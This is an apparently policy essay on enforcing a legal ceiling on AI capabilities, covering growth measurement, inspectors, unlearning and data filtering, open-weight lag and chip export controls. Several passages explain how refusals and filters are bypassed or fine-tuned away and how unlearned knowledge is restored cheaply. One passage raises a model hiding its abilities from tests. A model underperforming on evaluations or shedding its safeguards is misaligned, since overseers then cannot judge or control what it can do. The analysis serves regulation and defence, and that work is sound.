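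The evidence METR could publish comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale and could serve as a unit for a growth limit. METR found that scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' capabilities, or its models were less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

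METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also warned that models were nearing the maximum score on many of the tests, and that higher scores might not carry over to messier work.

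Suppose a law had capped growth at 1.5 times the earlier rate. METR's main estimate would put Anthropic over the cap, but the company's lawyers could point to the 1.4, or to the analysis that produced 1.1. A cap of three times the earlier rate would be easier to apply because all of METR's analyses came out below it. Current methods could therefore detect a very large breach of a growth limit, but a company could dispute a modest one for years.

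Other measures of growth give different rates. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but could not determine a precise rate because several curves fitted each measure well. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the length of tasks that models can complete, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months instead of the original seven. Task length grows about elevenfold in a year at the faster rate and a little over threefold at the slower one. The post acknowledges that the change could be an artefact of METR's choice of tasks.

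Measures of work inside a company are no more precise. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity.

A company's public models may also be a poor guide to its progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) A regulator who waited for each release would measure the growth late and might underestimate it.

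### Margins, inspectors and disclosure

Supporters of a ceiling can fairly reply that other regulators manage with imperfect tests by using safety margins, so they don't need to know exactly where the danger begins. American rules require an aircraft's structure to withstand one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service. Food regulators commonly take the highest dose of an additive that did no harm to animals and allow people a hundredth of it.

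An AI regulator could likewise set its test threshold well below the legal limit. If the law banned models that could complete 32-hour tasks, the regulator might stop any model that could complete eight-hour tasks, which would allow for a fourfold error in the test. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every 3.5 months, developers would be stopped about seven months before they reached the legal limit. Anthropic has already accepted a smaller tradeoff of this kind by choosing a "wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, which it admits block some harmless work.

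It is hard to say how wide the margin should be. Engineers can load a wing until it breaks, but nobody has comparable data on how far AI tests underestimate what a model can do. A regulator could start collecting some by retesting old models every year with the newest methods and recording how much their scores rose. But a margin works best when ability grows smoothly. Mowshowitz expects someone eventually to find a way around the weaknesses that hold models back in biology, and he doubts that Anthropic's tests would catch the resulting jump in ability in advance.

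On-site inspectors would help with some of these problems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and the SAFE AI Act would similarly put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could test models before release, fine-tune them, and compare how they perform in tests and in ordinary use. Independent researchers made a similar comparison when they measured the emissions of Volkswagen's cars on the road and found them higher than in official tests.

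METR's recent work shows how much an evaluator's access matters. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 before its release, using ordinary access to the model and information that Anthropic supplied. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully, but was uncertain and referred readers to its longer investigation for a broader picture. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that even in that investigation METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

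METR also had access by Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. Before or during the work, Anthropic offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's contribution. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions. Government inspectors with a legal right of entry would not face that risk, though they too might hope for a job at the company.

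A duty to disclose would cover the evidence that companies now withhold. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions. A law could require companies to give the regulator the full evidence in confidence and publish a shorter version.

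The difference between the public and private versions can matter near a threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that in its private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

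The regulator would need raw results as well as conclusions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Simple questions can also help. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about GPT-5 increased METR's confidence that the model's test results were not misleading.

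Penalties for false answers would also discourage a developer from building a model to fail its tests. Volkswagen, which had rigged diesel cars to pass emissions tests, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. Disclosure works against this kind of deception because somebody at the company knows about it. But if a model underperforms of its own accord, its developer may have nothing to disclose, and inspectors would have to find the hidden ability themselves.

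## Removing a capability from a model

A developer whose model tests above a legal ceiling has to remove the forbidden ability or stop people from using it. It can retrain the model without the relevant material, try to make the finished model forget it (unlearning), or leave the ability in place and add refusals and filters. Refusals are cheap to add but easy to undo. Leaving the material out of training lasts longest, but a developer who decides on it late has to pay for a second training run.

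### Refusals and filters

Developers teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on dangerous requests paired with refusals. The model learns when to decline but keeps the knowledge it would have used to answer. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that reads requests and answers and blocks the ones it classifies as dangerous.

The owner of a hosted model can run filters that customers cannot switch off, and can update them when someone gets around them, as someone allegedly did with Anthropic's Fable 5. Rathi and Radford write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that methods that need few resources have defeated even the filters on leading hosted models.

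Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to run a filter, and can fine-tune the refusals away. Sometimes the model has few refusals to remove. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its open release in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with hacking.

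Whether refusals would satisfy a ceiling depends on the wording of the law. An open-weight model that has a banned capability but refuses to use it would probably violate the Sanders and Casar bill because of the bill's wording about easy modification. The owner of a hosted model could argue that customers cannot modify it, although a thief who took the weights could.

### Making a finished model forget

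The simplest form of unlearning reverses ordinary training. It adjusts a model's weights so that the model predicts chosen text worse, while normal training on other text protects the rest of its knowledge. Another common method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity when the unwanted topic comes up. Either method can bring a model's score on that topic close to what it would get by guessing.

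A low score does not show whether the knowledge is gone or only hard to reach. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this with unrelated facts, such as the years of different historical events. They made an 8-billion-parameter model unlearn a set of these facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them (only 628 examples), and tested it on the rest. Since the facts cannot be inferred from one another, any accuracy that returned must have come from knowledge still in the weights. With every method they tried, at least 88% of the accuracy returned, provided the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

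*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes that unlearning fails because the model learns to suppress the knowledge instead of losing it. Retraining then only has to remove the suppression. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), describes a test in which researchers restored a model's score on questions about dangerous biology without changing its weights. The score was 64.4% before the unlearning and 64.7% after the restoration.

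The knowledge can also return by accident. Companies often compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that compression alone can restore what a developer had tried to remove. Further training on an unrelated subject can do the same. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that such training tended to move the weights back along the path unlearning had taken.

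Some newer methods look stronger. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested one on a 7-billion-parameter model by retraining the model on the biology material it had unlearned. A standard method was highly vulnerable to this retraining, but the new one effectively prevented the knowledge from returning.

That is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks that the method's own designers tried. TAR, an earlier method designed to resist tampering, did less well when other people tested it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites two later studies in which TAR struggled against fine-tuning and made models less fluent. A regulator would therefore want independent attackers to test a new method before accepting it as compliance.

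### Leaving material out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried prevention instead, training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter discarded documents that contained at least two terms from a list they had drawn from 24,453 documents on risky biology. It removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. In a looser version, a small AI model reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and restored the harmless ones, which cut the share removed there to 5%. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

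Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version that did not show the options together. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

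The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology over 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's internal processing of a dangerous topic. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking but made no difference to the filtered models.

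The filtered models could still use the missing facts when someone supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with each question. Circuit breaking blocked this use of supplied facts, so it complements filtering, but no combination withstood both retraining and supplied facts.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the right passage could simply read it, so the model may add little. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a model that can search hundreds of papers and assemble a plan from them. These small models were too weak to test that case. On a hosted model, the ability to use material supplied by a search could be useful, because the owner could give trusted scientists a database of the missing material and withhold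 it from everybody else.

Filtering whole documents is also rather crude. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents, but it learned some French from stray phrases in them. A filter that removes every document containing a dangerous fragment discards a lot of harmless text with it. Rathi and Radford therefore removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, which had at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities.

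Rathi and Radford's largest token-filtered model predicted medical text so poorly that an ordinary model could have matched it with about 1/7,000 of the training compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both methods had more effect on larger models. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, which answers an old worry that a model without knowledge of a subject could not learn to refuse questions about it.

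The drawback of filtering is that a developer has to choose the forbidden subjects before training starts. If a regulator adds a subject later, or a test finds an unexpected ability, the developer must either pay for another full training run or use weaker methods. A ceiling that relied on filtering would therefore need a settled list of subjects before each large training run.

### Retraining an open-weight model

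Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so anyone with a copy can retrain it in private as often as they like. A safeguard lasts only as long as retraining the model to undo it costs more than an attacker can or will pay.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much retraining it takes to undo several removal methods, again with medicine as the stand-in. Glarou and Jaggi's own method adds active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, one step makes the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents that the filter removed. They then retrained each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

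The table gives the results for models of about one billion parameters. The middle columns show the increase in "loss" on test questions compared with an unfiltered model. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the right answers, so a larger increase means the model has lost more knowledge.

| Method | Increase in medical loss | Increase in biology loss | Increase in general loss | Retraining needed to recover (tokens) |
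|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 100,000 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 150,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2,090,000 |

Unlearning removed the most medical knowledge from the finished model, but its effect wore off under retraining almost as fast as that of document filtering alone. A regulator who tested the released model without retraining it would have ranked unlearning first.

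Undoing suppression took about 20 times as much retraining as undoing document filtering, and this advantage grew with the size of the model. But the absolute amount was tiny. Retraining on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish in 13 seconds.

This seems hard to reconcile with the 305 million tokens in O'Brien's experiment. Part of the difference probably comes from how the two studies measured performance. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict medical papers well, which a model can get better at by picking up the papers' vocabulary and style before it has learned much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. When Glarou and Jaggi kept retraining well past their stopping point, the suppressed model still did worse on medical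 questions than the model with document filtering alone.

Even the larger figure would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien's retraining took 17 hours on two chips, which someone could rent for about $100, and used less than a thousandth of the computation used to train the original model. O'Brien and colleagues say that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that anyone able to run the first hundred steps could run thousands more.

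They think good training material may be the harder thing to get. The relatively harmless biology, chemistry and cybersecurity material used in their test cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. These requirements could stop an amateur working alone, but would do much less to stop a government laboratory or anyone who receives the altered weights from someone who has already done the work.

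### Facts and skills

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, before publishing its weights. It had made the model by giving K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, extensive further training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during this training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in a general body of text and code and in a set of practice tasks on which the model learned by trial and error. It removed this material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

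Moonshot then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports scores of 33.3% for the original K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model.

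The further training therefore raised the score by 57 points with the security material and by 48 points without it. About five-sixths of the gain did not depend on the material Moonshot removed.

This is probably because breaking into a program mostly requires programming skill. The attacker has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does in unusual conditions, and keep correcting an attempt until it works. People who repair software do the same, and general coding tasks teach all three skills. The test also gave the model the code and a hint, much as O'Brien and colleagues gave their models the missing biology, so gaps in the model's stored knowledge would have mattered less.

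The nine-point drop somewhat understates the effect, because both scores were close to the maximum. The released model failed twice as many tasks, 19% instead of 9.5%. The removal might have made a bigger difference on harder tasks.

Moonshot's experiment also began after K3 had finished its original training, and Moonshot could not undo whatever K3 had learned about security by then. A model that had never seen such material might have scored well below 81%. Moonshot ran the comparison itself, on its own test, and the unrestricted version is not available for others to check. The scores also don't show how quickly a user could restore the missing nine points by retraining, although it would probably not take long with so much of the skill intact.

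Moonshot's stated aim was to keep freely available weights from pushing the limits of hacking ability, not to make the model harmless. It argued that defenders gain from open access, and it reports that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's standard, the 81% result could count as a success, but it would plainly fail under a ceiling that banned the ability to hack into computers.

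Tendencies, such as producing abuse or complying with harmful requests, pose a further problem. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other experiments in which models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to provoke into toxic output than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not on behaviour that requires no specific knowledge.

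If they are right, filtering suits only some of the capabilities the Sanders and Casar bill would ban. Helping to design a biological weapon depends heavily on specialised facts, and a filter can find many of the documents that contain them. Automating AI research depends on mathematics and programming, which are harder to filter out. Deception must be harder still, since it appears in most novels and much historical writing. For abilities like these, a developer might have to weaken the whole model, or leave the ability in place and control who uses it.

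Even for specialised facts, the experiments used models much weaker than the leading ones. K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which were not competitive even with other open models of their own size. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing biology from the chemistry and general science that the filter left in. But filtering and suppression both became more effective as the models grew, at least up to one or two billion parameters. Nobody has published a test on a leading model that shows which effect is stronger.

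### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

Removing a capability would be easy if the developer didn't mind the model losing others too. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, suppressing medical knowledge also removed some knowledge of biology, though the model's loss on biology questions rose only about a seventh as much as its loss on medicine. Unlearning did nearly twice as much damage to biology as suppression did, with little extra effect on medicine. Rathi and Radford also found a slight decline in biology after token filtering, but none in other sciences or the humanities.

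*Deep Ignorance* tested the filtered model's knowledge of harmless biology with school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with the dangerous material. The good results therefore show that a filtered model can still help a student with an ordinary biology course. They are little evidence of how well it would help someone working on a vaccine, who needs much of the same virology as an attacker.

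Stronger protection against retraining can also remove more of a model's general knowledge. *SAUL* (2026) compared several unlearning methods after adjusting each until the model scored close to guesswork on dangerous biology and hacking. On a broad test of academic knowledge, where guessing earns 25%, the model scored 41.4% with a method designed to resist retraining and 54.2% with the paper's new method. The methods differed in several ways, so resistance to retraining may not account for the whole gap.

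The released K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so Moonshot evidently kept it useful for ordinary coding. But Moonshot had removed only the material explicitly about security. Cutting the hacking score to about K3's 33% would probably have required removing general coding practice too, which would have removed much of the reason to use the model.

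## How quickly others reach the same capability

A ceiling that binds only American developers keeps an ability scarce until a developer it does not cover reaches the same level. Open-weight models are the best measure of how long that takes, because most of the strongest ones are Chinese and anyone can test them. In 2026 they were about two to eight months behind the best hosted models, depending on the ability and how the lag was measured.

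### Counting the lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag closed ones, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, he counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model matched its score and the release of its weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out on December 1 and was 175 days behind.

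The lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model is released, then grows by a day each day until a better one appears. By December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Epoch AI therefore averaged the lag over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found an average of four months, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

Epoch AI generously counted an open model as having caught up if the closed model was not significantly better. When it required the open model to score higher, the average lag rose to six months. The size of the gap also suggests a longer lag. Open models trailed by 8 points on Epoch AI's index, which is about seven months of progress at the rate the best score has risen since September 2024 (about 14 points a year).

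Even six months may underestimate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that this Chinese open-weight model scored 91.4% on a public set of science questions, about the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On a private test that involved rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 41.7%, while Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to an OpenAI model six months older. It had earlier put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

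Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by the length of the tasks each can complete. The best closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models could. The task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so open models were about 4.4 months behind. If it now doubles every 3.5 months, as another analysis found, the same gap in task length equals a lag of less than three months.

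### A longer lag in hacking

On July 17, 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models at building the visible parts of websites. A week later, a study by government testers, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. On the 32-step network attack that AISI had also given GPT-5.5, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

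AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on 70 short tasks, but only one almost seven months older on a longer network attack. AISI warns against applying these results to other abilities.

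Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, rates it equal to the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe it as able to build complete attacks by itself, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had done in April. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. If Barry's lag is measured from the August release, GLM-5.3 matches models from January or February, so it may be able to build complete attacks as Mythos Preview can, but less well.

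| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | 2 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Digital Watch, citing CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 | 8 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | Best available | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
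| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

All these estimates measure how far followers trail leaders who are still advancing. If a ceiling held the leaders at a fixed level, the lag would give a rough idea of when others would reach that level. It is a much weaker guide to when they would pass it, because they would no longer have a stronger model to learn from. The estimates also leave out models that companies keep for internal use, so the most advanced models may be further ahead of public ones than these figures suggest.

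### The price of a fixed level

An ability also gets cheaper to use once several developers have it. AISI compared pairs of models on the price of hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, or about 45 times less. GLM-5.2, released four months after Opus 4.6, was only about two and a half times cheaper. The two pairs differ too much to give a single rate of decline, and list prices reflect competition as well as technical progress.

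In November 2022, using a model that scored as well as GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT) on a broad test of academic knowledge cost $20 per million tokens. By October 2024, the price had fallen more than 280-fold to $0.07, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. That test was fairly easy by 2024, so the price of harder abilities may not fall at the same rate.

These are prices for using a model, which fall separately from the cost of training one. Cheaper training lets more developers reach a ceiling, and cheaper use lets more people exploit a model that has passed it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less before. Someone who runs a model at home avoids the last point of control, a hosting company that could monitor requests or close an account.

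### Distillation across a border

A Chinese company can learn from an American hosted model without obtaining its weights. Its staff send the model many questions and train their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation is common and is not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

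The follower's model can learn the stronger model's way of solving problems, writing code and using tools. The follower does not get the stronger model's training data or internal design, and it can't copy answers that the stronger model refuses to give. It also needs a capable model of its own to train, enough chips to train it and continued access to the stronger model.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than its other results implied. This is plausible, since American companies block many hacking requests but readily help people build websites. If so, safeguards on hosted models also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to developers who train on those models' outputs. GLM-5.3's strong results a month later suggest that the delay is short.

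Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much of their progress comes from distillation, but probably not all of it does. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the simplest explanation for Z.ai's success is that the company is very good at its work, which it has done for longer than almost anyone in the industry. The first GLM model appeared in March 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro less than eight weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which left little time to collect Fable's answers, train on them and test the result. If Moonshot learned from older and weaker models instead, it must have made up the remaining difference itself. Distillation may still have contributed a lot, and the companies have little reason to disclose it.

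How long an American ceiling would hold depends partly on how foreign developers catch up. If they rely mainly on distillation, which means training on the outputs of stronger models, they would slow down once they reached the ceiling, because no stronger American model would be available to train on. If they rely mainly on their own research, they could pass the ceiling within months, and limits on their supply of chips would then matter more than limits on American models.

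### The move to Chinese models

Critics also warn that customers would leave American products if a ceiling made those products worse. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. They write that Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of OpenRouter's tokens at the end of 2024 but most of them in 2026, with a share of about 61% among the leading models.

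The first figure agrees with OpenRouter's own study, *State of AI* (2025), written with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It found that Chinese open-weight models' weekly share of all traffic was as low as 1.2% in late 2024, then averaged about 13% over the following year and reached nearly 30% in some weeks. This is a large increase, but the 61% figure covers only the most popular models, so it does not establish a majority of all traffic. If those models carried half of all traffic, 61% of their usage would be about 30% of the total.

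OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Counting tokens also favours cheap models, because people can afford to use more of them. The figures are good evidence that price-conscious programmers will switch, but weaker evidence that hospitals, banks or governments will.

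Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denying technology to China may have sped up its progress by forcing its companies to build cheaper systems. They point out that the gap narrowed during three years of chip controls. But the gap would also have narrowed if the controls had slowed China somewhat and other advances had more than made up for it, so the timing alone cannot show which happened.

### Rebuilding a cipher and rebuilding a model

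Encryption spread with much less effort. In 1995 two Australian programmers, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, began releasing SSLeay, a free implementation of the protocol that Netscape used for secure connections. They worked from published descriptions and needed only ordinary computers. The American export limit did not apply to their work, so foreigners could get the full-strength encryption that Netscape could sell only at home.

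Programmers could also check that they had rebuilt a cipher correctly, because the same message and key always produce the same result. An AI developer who follows published research has no such check, and training a model costs far more than programming a cipher.

Once someone publishes a model's weights, a small team can use the model without training its own. The difficulty of training therefore delays the spread of a forbidden capability only while every developer able to reach it either obeys the ceiling or keeps its weights private.

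### What a few months are worth

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders so that they could look for flaws first. Fasano and colleagues describe this as a head start on attackers, who by August could get GLM-5.3 and use simple techniques to bypass its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

A head start helps only if repairs reach users in time. Suppose that every two months, half of the machines still exposed to a flaw receive the fix. A quarter would still be exposed after a four-month head start, and about 9% after a seven-month one. Neither head start would help old industrial equipment that nobody updates.

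Publishing a security fix can also help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to study fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each.

The workload that response teams can handle is another bottleneck. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical flaws in October 2026 that strained the teams who respond to attacks. He took the extra work as a sign that the system was functioning. More time would have let those teams spread out the work only if someone had told them about the flaws earlier.

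This kind of preparation is harder in biology. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, almost eleven months later. A delay of four to seven months would therefore be too short to develop and test a similar vaccine, even if scientists knew which pathogen to prepare for. The delay could still help if people used it to stockpile masks, improve ventilation or check orders for synthetic DNA, but otherwise it would only postpone the same disaster.

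Giving defenders early access also differs from a ceiling because it lets them keep a lead of several months as models improve. A ceiling on American developers would hold American defenders at a fixed level while foreign models caught up. Once a foreign open-weight model passed the ceiling, attackers could use a stronger model than any American company could legally offer. Defenders could download the foreign model too, unless the law also banned possessing it, as the Sanders and Casar bill would.

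## Enforcement through chips and data centres

Limits on AI may last longer than limits on encryption did, mainly because leading models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022, using numerical limits much like the old limit on encryption key length. China has been short of computing power ever since, but its companies have trained competitive models, partly on chips that Nvidia designed to fit the limits and partly on smuggled ones.

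### A supply chain with few suppliers

The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, which use ultraviolet light to print extremely fine circuits. Three companies, two in South Korea and one in the United States, supply nearly all the high-speed memory that sits beside the processor. A government with the cooperation of these few countries can cut off a buyer's supply.

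China has tried to build its own supply chain, led by Huawei. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, its share could fall to about 1% by 2028. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

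Large groups of chips are also hard to hide. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, uses about 1.3 kilowatts including its share of the server's power, roughly as much as an average American home. A site with 100,000 of them therefore needs about as much electricity as 100,000 homes, before cooling. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

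A data centre's power supply and building show only that it has a lot of chips. An inspector would need access to the chips or their records to tell whether the site is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

### Chips designed to fit the limit

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China if it both scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Processing performance is the number of operations a chip does each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16 = 15,824. The speed of data exchange matters because the chips in a large training run constantly share results.

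A chip needed a licence only if its processing performance and link speed both reached set thresholds, so Nvidia could comply by reducing the link speed alone. For China, it made the A800 and H800, which were versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links and the same processing performance for AI work.

| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Position under the rules |
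|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Needed a licence from October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Needed a licence from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free to export until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | Free to export until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free to export until April 2025 |

DeepSeek trained V3, one of the most competitive Chinese models, on 2,048 H800s, which the export rule had allowed. It also wrote software to use the chips' slower links efficiently.

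In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. The department also restricted weaker chips with high performance for their size, because buyers could otherwise wire many of them together. One of the new thresholds was 2,400, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just over 1% below the threshold.

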